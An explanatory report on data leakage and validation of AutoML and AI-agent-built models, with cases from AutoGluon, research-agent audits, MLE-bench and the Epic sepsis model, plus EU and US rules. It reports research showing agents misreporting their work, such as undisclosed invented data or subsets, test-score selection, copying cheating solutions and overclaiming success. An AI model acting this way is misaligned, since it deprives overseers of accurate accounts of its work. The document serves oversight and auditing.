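AutoML software can also introduce leakage itself. In stacking, the open-source tool AutoGluon trains several models and then a second layer of models that use the first layer's predictions as extra inputs. If the first layer made predictions for loans it had trained on, those predictions would be too accurate, and the second layer would learn to rely on them too much. AutoGluon's *How It Works* describes the standard precaution, which is to divide the loans into folds and predict each loan with a model that did not train on it.

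Even so, some information about the outcomes can get through. In an extreme case, there are 100 loans, eight of which ended in default, and each loan is its own fold. Suppose the first-layer model has learned nothing useful and always predicts the default rate among the 99 loans it trained on. For a borrower who defaulted, the prediction is

$$\frac{7}{99} \approx 7.1\%$$

because that borrower's own default is not among the 99. For a borrower who repaid, it is

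$$\frac{8}{99} \approx 8.1\%$$

The second layer can learn that the lower number means default. It would then classify every loan correctly, including those set aside for validation. But every new applicant would get a prediction of 8%, so the model could not distinguish between them. The effect is much weaker with fewer, larger folds.

AutoGluon's *Version 1.0.0* release notes announce a feature to reduce "stacked overfitting" but don't explain how the problem arises. A leak like the one above is a possible cause. *악성 URL 분류 AI 경진대회 2*, a blog post about a competition to classify malicious web addresses, includes a log from a February 2025 run that shows how the feature works. AutoGluon trains copies of itself on part of the data and tests them on the rest. If stacking overfits, AutoGluon switches it off. In that run, the check could take up to 15 minutes of the remaining hour.

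Roth had also predicted that stacking would inflate scores, but found no inflation on average in experiments on public datasets. Both findings can be true if the fault is rare or depends on how a tool implements stacking. Scoring the finished model on loans that AutoGluon had never received would have exposed the fault. Inspecting the uploaded data would not have, because AutoGluon created the leaky inputs during training.

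## Tests of AI agents that build models and write up results

A model-building agent can introduce leakage anywhere in the code it writes, and it may also write the report that a practitioner reads before approving the result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Given a description of a research task, each can plan experiments, write and run the code, and produce a finished paper without human help. The researchers looked for four faults: a preference for easy datasets, leakage, reporting whichever metric looks best, and selecting results by their test scores.

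The researchers invented a classification task instead of using existing datasets, because a language model may have been trained on material about those and could score well from memory. Each case is a string of symbols, each with a shape and a colour, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Nobody had published anything about the task, and the researchers knew every correct answer.

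### Wrong labels as a trap

To find out whether the agents peeked at test data, Luo and colleagues switched the labels of a random 20% or 30% of the 10,000 test cases from "accept" to "reject" or the reverse. They did the same to the 5,000 validation cases and, in half of the runs, to the 20,000 training cases.

A model that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will be marked wrong on every switched label, so its measured accuracy will be about 80% when 20% of the labels are wrong and about 70% when 30% are. The switches follow no pattern, so a model can predict them only if it has received information about the test labels. A score well above the 80% or 70% ceiling is therefore a sign of leakage. The researchers told the agents that this ceiling was the best known result, but did not mention that any labels were wrong.

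They ran each system 20 times and found no peeking by either. This is good evidence for the runs that produced a strong model. In one of them, Agent Laboratory's model scored 79.8% against a ceiling of 80%. If it had also memorised a tenth of the test labels, it would have scored 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.798, or 81.8%, which is above the ceiling.

The trap is much less sensitive when the model is poor. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 models scored below 60%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. A model that guessed on the rest would have to memorise 60% of the test labels to reach 80%, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Milder leakage in those nine runs would not have shown up in the score.

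### Subsets and made-up data

Five of The AI Scientist's 20 runs exceeded the ceiling, and three of those had a reported score of 100%. The agent got these scores by replacing the supplied data with a subset or with data it generated itself, rather than by peeking. A perfect score is practically impossible on a large sample with 20% or 30% wrong labels, so those three models were presumably tested on clean data that the agent had generated.

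Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, once with a subset and once with invented data, and disclosed this in neither paper. The AI Scientist also sometimes failed to disclose it. The run with invented data scored 66% against a ceiling of 70%, so the score did not look suspicious. The reason recorded in the log, to speed up training or prototyping, was harmless, since programmers often try out code on a small sample. The agent's fault was reporting the result as if it came from the full dataset.

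An agent might try its code on 500 invented loans and then report the AUC as the lender's test result. A reviewer could not tell this from the report, but could find out by asking which file the script scored and how many rows it had. The explanation plot might look sensible too, because an agent inventing loans would probably make low-income borrowers more likely to default.

### Choosing which results to report

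In the test of dataset choice, the agents had to pick four of 20 datasets that differed in difficulty. They saw only each dataset's code name and best previous score. The researchers had made up the scores to match the difficulty. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list, regardless of the list's order, in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it could see the previous scores, and 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory's habit looks careless rather than self-serving, but The AI Scientist clearly favoured datasets with high scores.

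The choice of metric also depended on the wording of the task. The researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, then switched test labels so that one would look better. Neither system consistently reported the better-looking measure. But when the task description listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used something else, such as the training loss. An analyst who asks for AUC should therefore check that the reported number is an AUC.

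The most serious fault was in how the systems chose among finished experiments. Both use a language model to choose which experiment to develop further or report, and the model's input includes the test scores. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and picked five candidates from each whose training, validation and test scores ranked them in the same order. Then they reversed the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

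| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second to fourth | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same candidates both times. The 200 choices came from only 20 projects, so they are not fully independent, but a rise from 0% to 49% is far too large to be due to chance.

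A test score that influences the choice of model has become a validation score, and selection bias then inflates the chosen model's score. One could still defend the choice here, because a candidate with a high validation score and a low test score looks overfitted, and a sensible person might also avoid it. The designers could fix the bias by hiding the test scores until the system has chosen, but not just by using a more capable language model, which would still see them.

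### What an auditor can find in the files

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project. In one setting it received only the finished paper, and in the other it also received the trace log and the code.

| | Paper only | Paper, trace log and code |
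|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on dataset choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Correct verdicts on leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Correct verdicts on metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Correct verdicts on selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone gave the auditor almost no help. Because the auditor was a machine, the experiment measures how much evidence the documents contain, not how well people read them. A person with the log and the code might do better because she knows the business, or worse because she stops reading partway through. With only the paper, she would have as little evidence as the machine did.

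There are reasons to be cautious about the 80% figure for leakage. Neither system had leaked test data, so the researchers created the faulty examples by changing the code to put the test set into the training set and editing the logs to match, which is one of the most blatant forms of leakage. The auditor also knew which fault to look for and had written rules for recognising it, an advantage like the warning that Adebayo and colleagues gave half of their participants. Because there were only two settings, the result does not separate the value of the log from the value of the code.

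False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the experiment, where half of the projects were faulty. If a company had 1,000 agent-built models and 100 were faulty, then at the rates in the table the auditor would flag 78 of the faulty models and 270 of the sound ones, so only 22% of its warnings would be right. The warnings would still help the company decide which models to check first, because about 3% of the 652 unflagged models would be faulty, compared with 10% overall.

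### Checkers inside the agent

An audit of finished work may come after the agent has spent hours improving a model with a data leak. In MLE-STAR, Nam and colleagues placed the check before each run. A language model reads the whole script, copies out the part that prepares the validation and test data, and checks whether information from those data influences training. If the model finds that it does, the software uses a second prompt to get a corrected version of only that part, then puts the correction back into the script.

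Their example of a run without this checker comes from a Kaggle competition. During the search, the agent raised its validation accuracy from 81.9% to 86.8%, while its accuracy on the test data fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. It had built inputs from the outcome column, which the test data do not contain. Someone judging by the validation score would have approved the worse model.

The example shows how much damage a leak can do, but one competition does not establish how often the checker finds leaks or mistakenly changes sound code. The checker's instructions cover how a script handles rows, so it would probably catch a median calculated from all 20,000 loans but let through a column of reminder letters.

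In an appendix, Nam and colleagues print plans that the agent wrote, and these give reason not to be reassured when an agent mentions leakage. One plan recommends preprocessing the training and validation sets separately "to avoid data leakage". The usual rule, which the same plan describes correctly a few lines later, is to prepare the validation data with values calculated from the training data. Another plan calls for training a second-layer model on predictions for the training rows, apparently from models that had already trained on those rows. AutoGluon divides its data into folds to prevent this fault.

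MLE-STAR's other check, the data usage checker, runs once, before the agent starts refining its first script. A language model compares the script with the task description and, if the script doesn't use all the information provided, rewrites it to include the rest. In a competition about the properties of materials, the first script left out a set of files on crystal geometry. With the checker, the error fell by about 5%, from 0.0591 to 0.0559.

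This is sensible in a competition, where the organisers have normally removed information that contestants should not have, but it could do harm in a company. If the lender's analyst mentions the reminder letters in the task description and the first script leaves them out, the checker is instructed to add them. To prevent this, she would have to notice the problem herself and state explicitly that the column must not be used.

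### Validation scores that do not hold up

These systems are old by the standards of late 2026. Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist write its code with o3-mini, and most of Nam's results come from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer agents build much better models, but they still have to choose among their own attempts, and evidence from 2026 suggests this remains difficult.

Researchers can measure the problem with MLE-bench, the most common test for such agents, by comparing an agent's validation scores with its scores on held-out data. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, MLE-bench splits the training data from each of 75 past Kaggle competitions into new training and test sets, then grades the agent against test labels it never receives.

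*AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final submission by its test score, instead of its validation score, raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. It names several causes of this difference. Agents sometimes game the metric they report themselves. They also use the same validation data to improve their models and to make the final choice. Programming errors can inflate a validation score, and an agent that searches for high scores will keep them. However, no honest procedure could achieve the full gain, because the highest of many test scores is partly due to luck.

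Brilliantov and colleagues tried two remedies with stronger agents. The first was a set of strict validation rules in the prompt, meant to reduce leakage. The second was hidden validation, in which software outside the agent splits the training data in a fixed way and withholds the answers for one part. Their experiment was too small to support a firm conclusion about either. They suspect that the gap between the chosen submission and the best one depends less on how many submissions there are than on how many different validation methods they use, but they did not test this.

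That suspicion is plausible, since the attempt with the easiest test may well get the highest score. With a hidden split, every attempt would be tested on the same loans, but somebody would still have to choose those loans well.

*Assembling Insights* gives an example of a good validation choice. The test data contain rules that do not occur in the 2,029 training rows, so the validation code leaves out one rule at a time, trains on the others and tests on the one left out. A lender that wants to expand into new regions could similarly leave out one region at a time. An agent can easily write that code if it knows about the planned expansion, but the data table is unlikely to include that information.

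### Short descriptions as a test for overfitting

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) approaches the problem from the agent's finished strategy. It asks how much information about the validation set has found its way into that strategy, and whether a failure to compress the strategy can expose overfitting. (A token is a short piece of text, roughly a word or part of one.)

Ten yes-or-no decisions can describe 1,024 strategies. If an agent's whole strategy comes down to ten such decisions, luck can add only about four points to its accuracy on 1,000 validation cases, as it can for the best of 1,000 candidates in an AutoML search. A strategy that treats hundreds of individual cases specially needs a much longer description, and can encode the validation answers almost one by one.

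A reviewer could apply this by asking the agent for a one-paragraph summary of its method, then having a fresh agent rebuild the model from only that summary and the training data. If the new model scores far lower on the validation set, the original relied on something the summary left out. But the test can miss a flaw that even a short summary would reproduce. For example, a model rebuilt from the instruction "Train boosted trees on every column" would still use the reminder letters.

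### Gaming the metric

An agent games a metric when it raises the score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, without making the model better. This differs from ordinary overfitting, which can happen even to a careful person.

Recent evidence on how often AI agents cheat is mixed. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026), Sumer Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. After viewing a cheating solution that had been accepted, 94% of the agents copied one. The behaviour persisted on new problems, and even after rejection. These were general coding agents, and the 94% applies to agents that had just seen a cheat succeed, not to agents in ordinary work.

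It is still relevant to a company that lets its agents learn from a library of approved pipelines, because a reviewer who approves one gamed pipeline may be approving many later ones. Holding back a suspicious pipeline until someone has read its code would be a small burden by comparison.

By contrast, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. (Christian Cawley is a journalist, not the researcher who wrote about selection bias with Talbot.) The two findings are compatible, since a model may rarely cheat on its own initiative and still follow a bad example. If cheating becomes rare, reviewers will have less practice in recognising it and perhaps less reason to look for it.

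A good way to check for gaming is to use a measure that the agent did not optimize for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for ways to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception. The agents worked to improve scores on public benchmarks, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn conversations, and on larger models. The improvements carried over, which makes gaming an unlikely explanation.

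They see their task as relatively safe to automate because a benchmark shows whether a method works. They warn that on tasks that are hard to supervise, flawed human judgement can let an agent's errors pass. Building a credit model carries the same risk, even though AUC is an objective number, because the lender has no independent benchmark. Someone has to decide which loans make a fair test, and a mistake in that decision can go unnoticed.

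### Agents on real research tasks

Work inside a research organisation often lacks the clear goal and fixed grading rule of a competition, so agents' results on it are a better guide to what a reviewer will have to catch. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's own agents succeeded in 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed in about 75% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models.

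An agent's record on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another. A team that has watched an agent handle training runs well for months may also trust its evaluation code, although nobody has checked whether that trust is deserved. The OpenAI figures also measure how often agents complete tasks, not how often faults are detected. People monitoring a training run look for signs such as a loss that stops falling, but leakage usually makes the loss curves look better.

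Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested agents on its own work and held them to the standards it sets for its employees. It gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

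One failure in that test occurred when GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other language models. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of its report would have learned that many runs failed, but to recognise the mistake, they would have had to wonder whether the setup caused the failures and then look up the limit.

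A similar mistake with the loan data could easily look like an insight to a manager. If an agent's code misread incomes written with a comma as zero, and the branches that use commas were in a poorer region, the agent might report that applicants with no income are a distinct high-risk group. The claim would be true of the data as the agent read them.

Hong and colleagues observe that work of this quality can help, but a person still has to evaluate it and fix each mistake. They found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement. They removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch now partly automates the task.

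A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* They did better, but again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a practitioner could not have predicted from the benchmarks which agent's work would need more correction. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

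Epoch's staff graded this work by hand, so these are also examples of people reviewing agents successfully, though nobody knows how many faults the graders missed. The graders were experts in the tasks, had a list of requirements for each, and expected to find faults. An analyst at a lender who is approving her twentieth model of the year may have the same expertise, but she has no such list and doesn't expect to find faults.

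An agent's own account of its success is not a good substitute for an independent check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. Owen and Bye answer their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They could check the agents' claims by comparing the results with the human method. A lender that asks an agent for the best possible credit model can't make that kind of comparison unless it keeps an older model it trusts.

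### Agents as reviewers

The case for letting agents do the checking is stronger than it may seem from their mistakes, because people are not very good at it. The data scientists in Kaur's first study noticed a quarter of the planted faults in the data, while the machine auditor flagged 78% of faulty projects when it had the logs and code. The faults were too different for a direct comparison. Regardless, an agent can read the complete log of a search with thousands of candidates, count duplicate rows, rerun the pipeline with a split by date, and then check the next model just as thoroughly. Queen and colleagues' reviewers also found many more errors when an audit agent helped them.

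The main argument against it is that a language model may judge its own work too favourably. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues (not the Yang who wrote the notebook audit). More capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and greater capability could make the bias worse. Hong also found that the models at Epoch preferred their own output to better work by people.

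This bias matters a lot when the reviewer has to judge quality, which leaves room for preference. If an agent compares its own pipeline with one that a data scientist built by hand and recommends its own, that is weak evidence that its pipeline is better. The bias matters less for a narrow factual check, such as whether any borrower appears in both the training and the test data, because a few lines of code can settle the question. An agent may also be less biased towards the output of another developer's model, which is a reason not to let the builder review its own work.

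A second auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two auditors each flag 78% of faulty projects and 30% of sound ones, and the company investigates only projects that both flag. If their errors are independent, both will flag 61% of the faulty projects and 9% of the sound ones. Among the 1,000 models from the earlier example, this gives 61 correct warnings and 81 false ones, so 43% of the warnings are right instead of 22%. If the second auditor makes the same errors as the first, the share stays at 22% and the company pays for a second audit that adds nothing. Two copies of one language model with the same instructions are probably closer to this second case.

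The extra accuracy also means missing 39 faulty models instead of 22. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a bad model. For credit decisions, it may be better to investigate every project that either auditor flags. If the auditors' errors are independent, this would catch 95% of the faulty models but also flag 51% of the sound ones, which is close to asking a person to review everything.

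An agent and an analyst can divide the work according to what each can find out. The agent can list every column in the loan table, show which ones the model relies on, and mark those with no record of when staff fill them in. The analyst can then ask the colleagues who keep the records about the marked columns.

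## Models in use: faults found by independent validation, and what regulators require

A reviewer who has checked every column still doesn't know how a model will perform at another lender or in another year. Finding out requires external validation, in which the finished model is tested on data from another place or time, ideally by people who did not build it. Medicine has many published external validations, including some of models that doctors built with AutoML.

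### Medical models built with AutoML

*Clinical performance of automated machine learning* (Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan et al., 2024) reviewed 82 studies that used AutoML for diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decisions. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.35, which is worse than chance, to a perfect 1. When researchers tested models on outside data, the test sets contained 27 to 34,128 cases. A set of 27 is too small to be of much use. A model that gets 24 right scores 89%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 98%.

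The reviewers judged 47 of the 82 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias. The most common reasons were that researchers had used old, often public data instead of following new patients, and had no suitable model or doctor for comparison. In 27 of those 47, the researchers still drew a conclusion about how well AutoML works. None of the 82 studies met the reporting criterion on errors and safety problems in the results.

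The conclusions were also too favourable. Of the 57 studies whose text compared AutoML with conventional methods, 28 concluded that it was superior and 29 that it was comparable. The reported figures supported only 11 of the 28 claims of superiority and 16 of the 29 claims of equality. The models were not necessarily bad. AutoML had the highest AUC in 28 of 37 direct comparisons, but only 17 comparisons included confidence intervals, and AutoML's lead was statistically significant in six of those 17.

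Two studies illustrate what testing on outside data can add. In *Use of Endoscopic Images in the Prediction of Submucosal Invasion*, researchers used software with a graphical interface to build models that judge how deep a stomach tumour has grown. Their best model was right in 89.3% of cases in an external test, which they considered much better than an earlier hand-built model. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians who wrote no code trained a model on photographs from UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers. They then tested it on patients, many of whom had disease in the fovea, the centre of the retina. The results suggested that the model depends on that region, so its accuracy probably varies with how many diseased eyes a clinic sees.

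In both studies, the people who built the model also ran the external test, so they could choose which patients to include and which results to emphasise. Other studies report only internal tests. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* presents a model that, on an internal test set, correctly classified 91% of the images that showed a need for referral and 94% of the others. An internal test set shares any peculiarity of the training images, such as one clinic's camera.

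Some of the literature on AutoML in medicine describes work done largely by hand. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, a review of diabetes prediction, covers 13 studies, of which only two used fully automated pipelines and ten relied mainly on manual work. Most research on AutoML in medicine also tests models before anyone uses them on patients. The best-documented case of a fault that persisted in daily use involves a model that people built by conventional means.

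### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use medical record software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis. The model is a logistic regression, not an AutoML product, and Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and the hospital sets the score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

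In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) summarises the study. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them (12%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or two thirds.

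In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the difference. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores that came too late. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, only that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

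### Treatment orders as inputs

The model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis typically orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics, so those orders are a very good sign that a patient has it. But by the time an alert based on them appears, the doctor already suspects sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They calculated the model's performance on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital three times, each with an earlier cut-off for the scores. The strictest version counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that somebody is considering sepsis.

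| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital looks excellent or useless depending on which scores the evaluator includes. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the formal criteria, so the second row still includes many scores from after a clinician suspected sepsis.

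The treatment orders may not explain the whole drop. Early in a stay, the record contains less information, and patients whose sepsis no doctor has yet recognised are probably harder for a model to identify too. But the AUC was 0.61 when Kamran and colleagues cut off the scores at the order for fluids and 0.53 when they cut them off at the blood culture, which suggests the model gained a lot from information around the time of the culture. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects the data encode the clinicians' own suspicion, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

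The leak in the lender's table came from reminder letters, which no new applicant has received, but the antibiotic order is already in the patient's record when the software calculates the score. A reviewer who asked only whether each input would be available in use would therefore approve it. To catch the problem, she would also have to ask whether the score arrives before the decision it is supposed to prompt. The lender would have the same problem if it used a model to choose which borrowers to call and one input recorded whether staff had already called them.

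### Epic's reply and the second version

Hospitals had been able to use the model for about three years by the time the Michigan study appeared. The researchers attributed its wide adoption to "the ease of integration within the EHR [electronic health record] and loose federal regulations", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. A hospital that already had Epic's software could get the model without a separate purchase or much technical work, so perhaps nobody had to ask how well it performed there.

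Epic disputed the findings in a statement to Kat Jercich, who covered the study in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would, and had picked a low alert threshold suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. The threshold also doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, because AUC doesn't depend on it.

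Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. This figure comes from the study, which counted 183 flagged patients who had not received antibiotics in time. That is a real benefit, but the model produced about 38 alerts for each such patient. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what else nurses and doctors would have done with the time spent on alerts, and on whether they still take alerts seriously after the first few dozen.

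Epic later replaced the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that development began in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, so its publication could not have prompted the work. Customers got the new version in August 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic changed its definition of sepsis to match the international one and began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before use.

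*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the new version outperformed the old one on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also passed the kind of test that the first had failed, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

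It still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. There is also some doubt about how to score a model that makes a prediction every few minutes. The usual method takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 with that method, but only 0.62 when every prediction is evaluated separately. Wong and colleagues also evaluated predictions separately and got 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the health system and how far ahead the model had to predict.

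These differences between hospitals limit what any one validation can show. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Michigan's result of 0.63 was therefore probably at the low end. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the study.

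### How far a single case goes

The Epic case shows that a serious weakness can get past the developer's tests, the hospitals that turned the model on, and the clinicians who saw its alerts every day. One case can't establish how often this happens, and faults caught in time mostly go unreported. A hospital that tried the model, found it inadequate and left it off had little reason to publish the result, and a developer who removes a leaky input before release has even less.

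Michigan had stored the scores and employed researchers who could analyse them, and the model was important enough for a leading journal to publish the result. A model that one analyst builds with AutoML for one small lender will probably never get that attention, so its faults may go unnoticed. The Michigan case is also only indirect evidence about automatically generated models. An automated search given the same hospital records would probably favour antibiotic orders as a predictor too, but these studies report no comparable failure of an AutoML model.

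### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires somebody to look for such faults before a model is put to a use that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Two of its articles directly concern human checking.

Article 10 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep track of where its data came from and how the data were prepared, and to examine the data for gaps and for biases that could harm people. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A lender that builds a credit model with AutoML and uses it under its own name is the provider, so these duties fall on the lender, not the company that sold it the software.

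Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

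Neither article applies yet to these systems. Both were due to take effect for high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, including credit. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market before those dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, so an old model with leakage could stay in use longer than a new one.

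Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This may help companies that could not compare error rates between groups because they had no record of who belonged to each group.

Article 10 works much like the checklists for researchers. Following it could expose the problem with the reminder letters, but only if whoever documents the column thinks to ask when its values are recorded, which the article does not require. For credit models, the provider also assesses its own compliance.

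Under Article 14, the overseer would be a loan officer who sees one applicant at a time. If the model included the reminder letters, almost every applicant would look safe, and an experienced officer might notice that. She could not detect duplicate rows in the test data, because they are not visible in any single decision.

### Validation in US banks

The 2011 guidance for US banks on checking models came closer than most rules to requiring independent validation. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it on 17 April 2026.

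Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. Validators assess the model's design, including the choice of data and the assumptions, and compare its outputs with what happened. The bank continues to monitor the model after that. Regulators also expect "effective challenge", a critical review by subject experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

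The 2011 guidance stated that people who were not responsible for building or using a model should generally validate it. The new text keeps the idea of independence but makes the quality of a validation depend on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". This is sensible, because an independent validator who only reads the summary will miss more than a careful colleague of the developer. The risk is that a bank saves money by letting the developer's team check its own work.

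The new text is also not binding. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face criticism solely for ignoring it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Regulators can still act against a bank if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It covers other AI models, so it applies to a credit model from an AutoML tool. How it applies to models built by an AI agent is less clear. The agent itself is excluded, but the boosted trees it produces are an ordinary statistical model, and the text doesn't suggest that it matters whether a person or an agent wrote the code. A bank would be wise to validate them like any other model. In April, the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks'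 use of AI, including agents.

The table compares what each rule would do about the lender's leak and the late scores in Epic's model if the rule applied to both.

| Rule | Check | Who does it | Reminder letters | Late sepsis scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Origin, preparation and suitability of the data | The provider | Found if someone asks when staff fill in the column | Found if someone questions how the data define the start of sepsis |
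| AI Act, Article 14 | Monitoring and overriding the system in use | People chosen by the deployer | Found if approvals jump | Found if staff notice that alerts follow treatment |
| US bank guidance | Validation before use, then comparison with real outcomes | Objective experts, inside or outside the bank | Found in the review of data, or when outcomes arrive | Found only if the validators leave out late scores |

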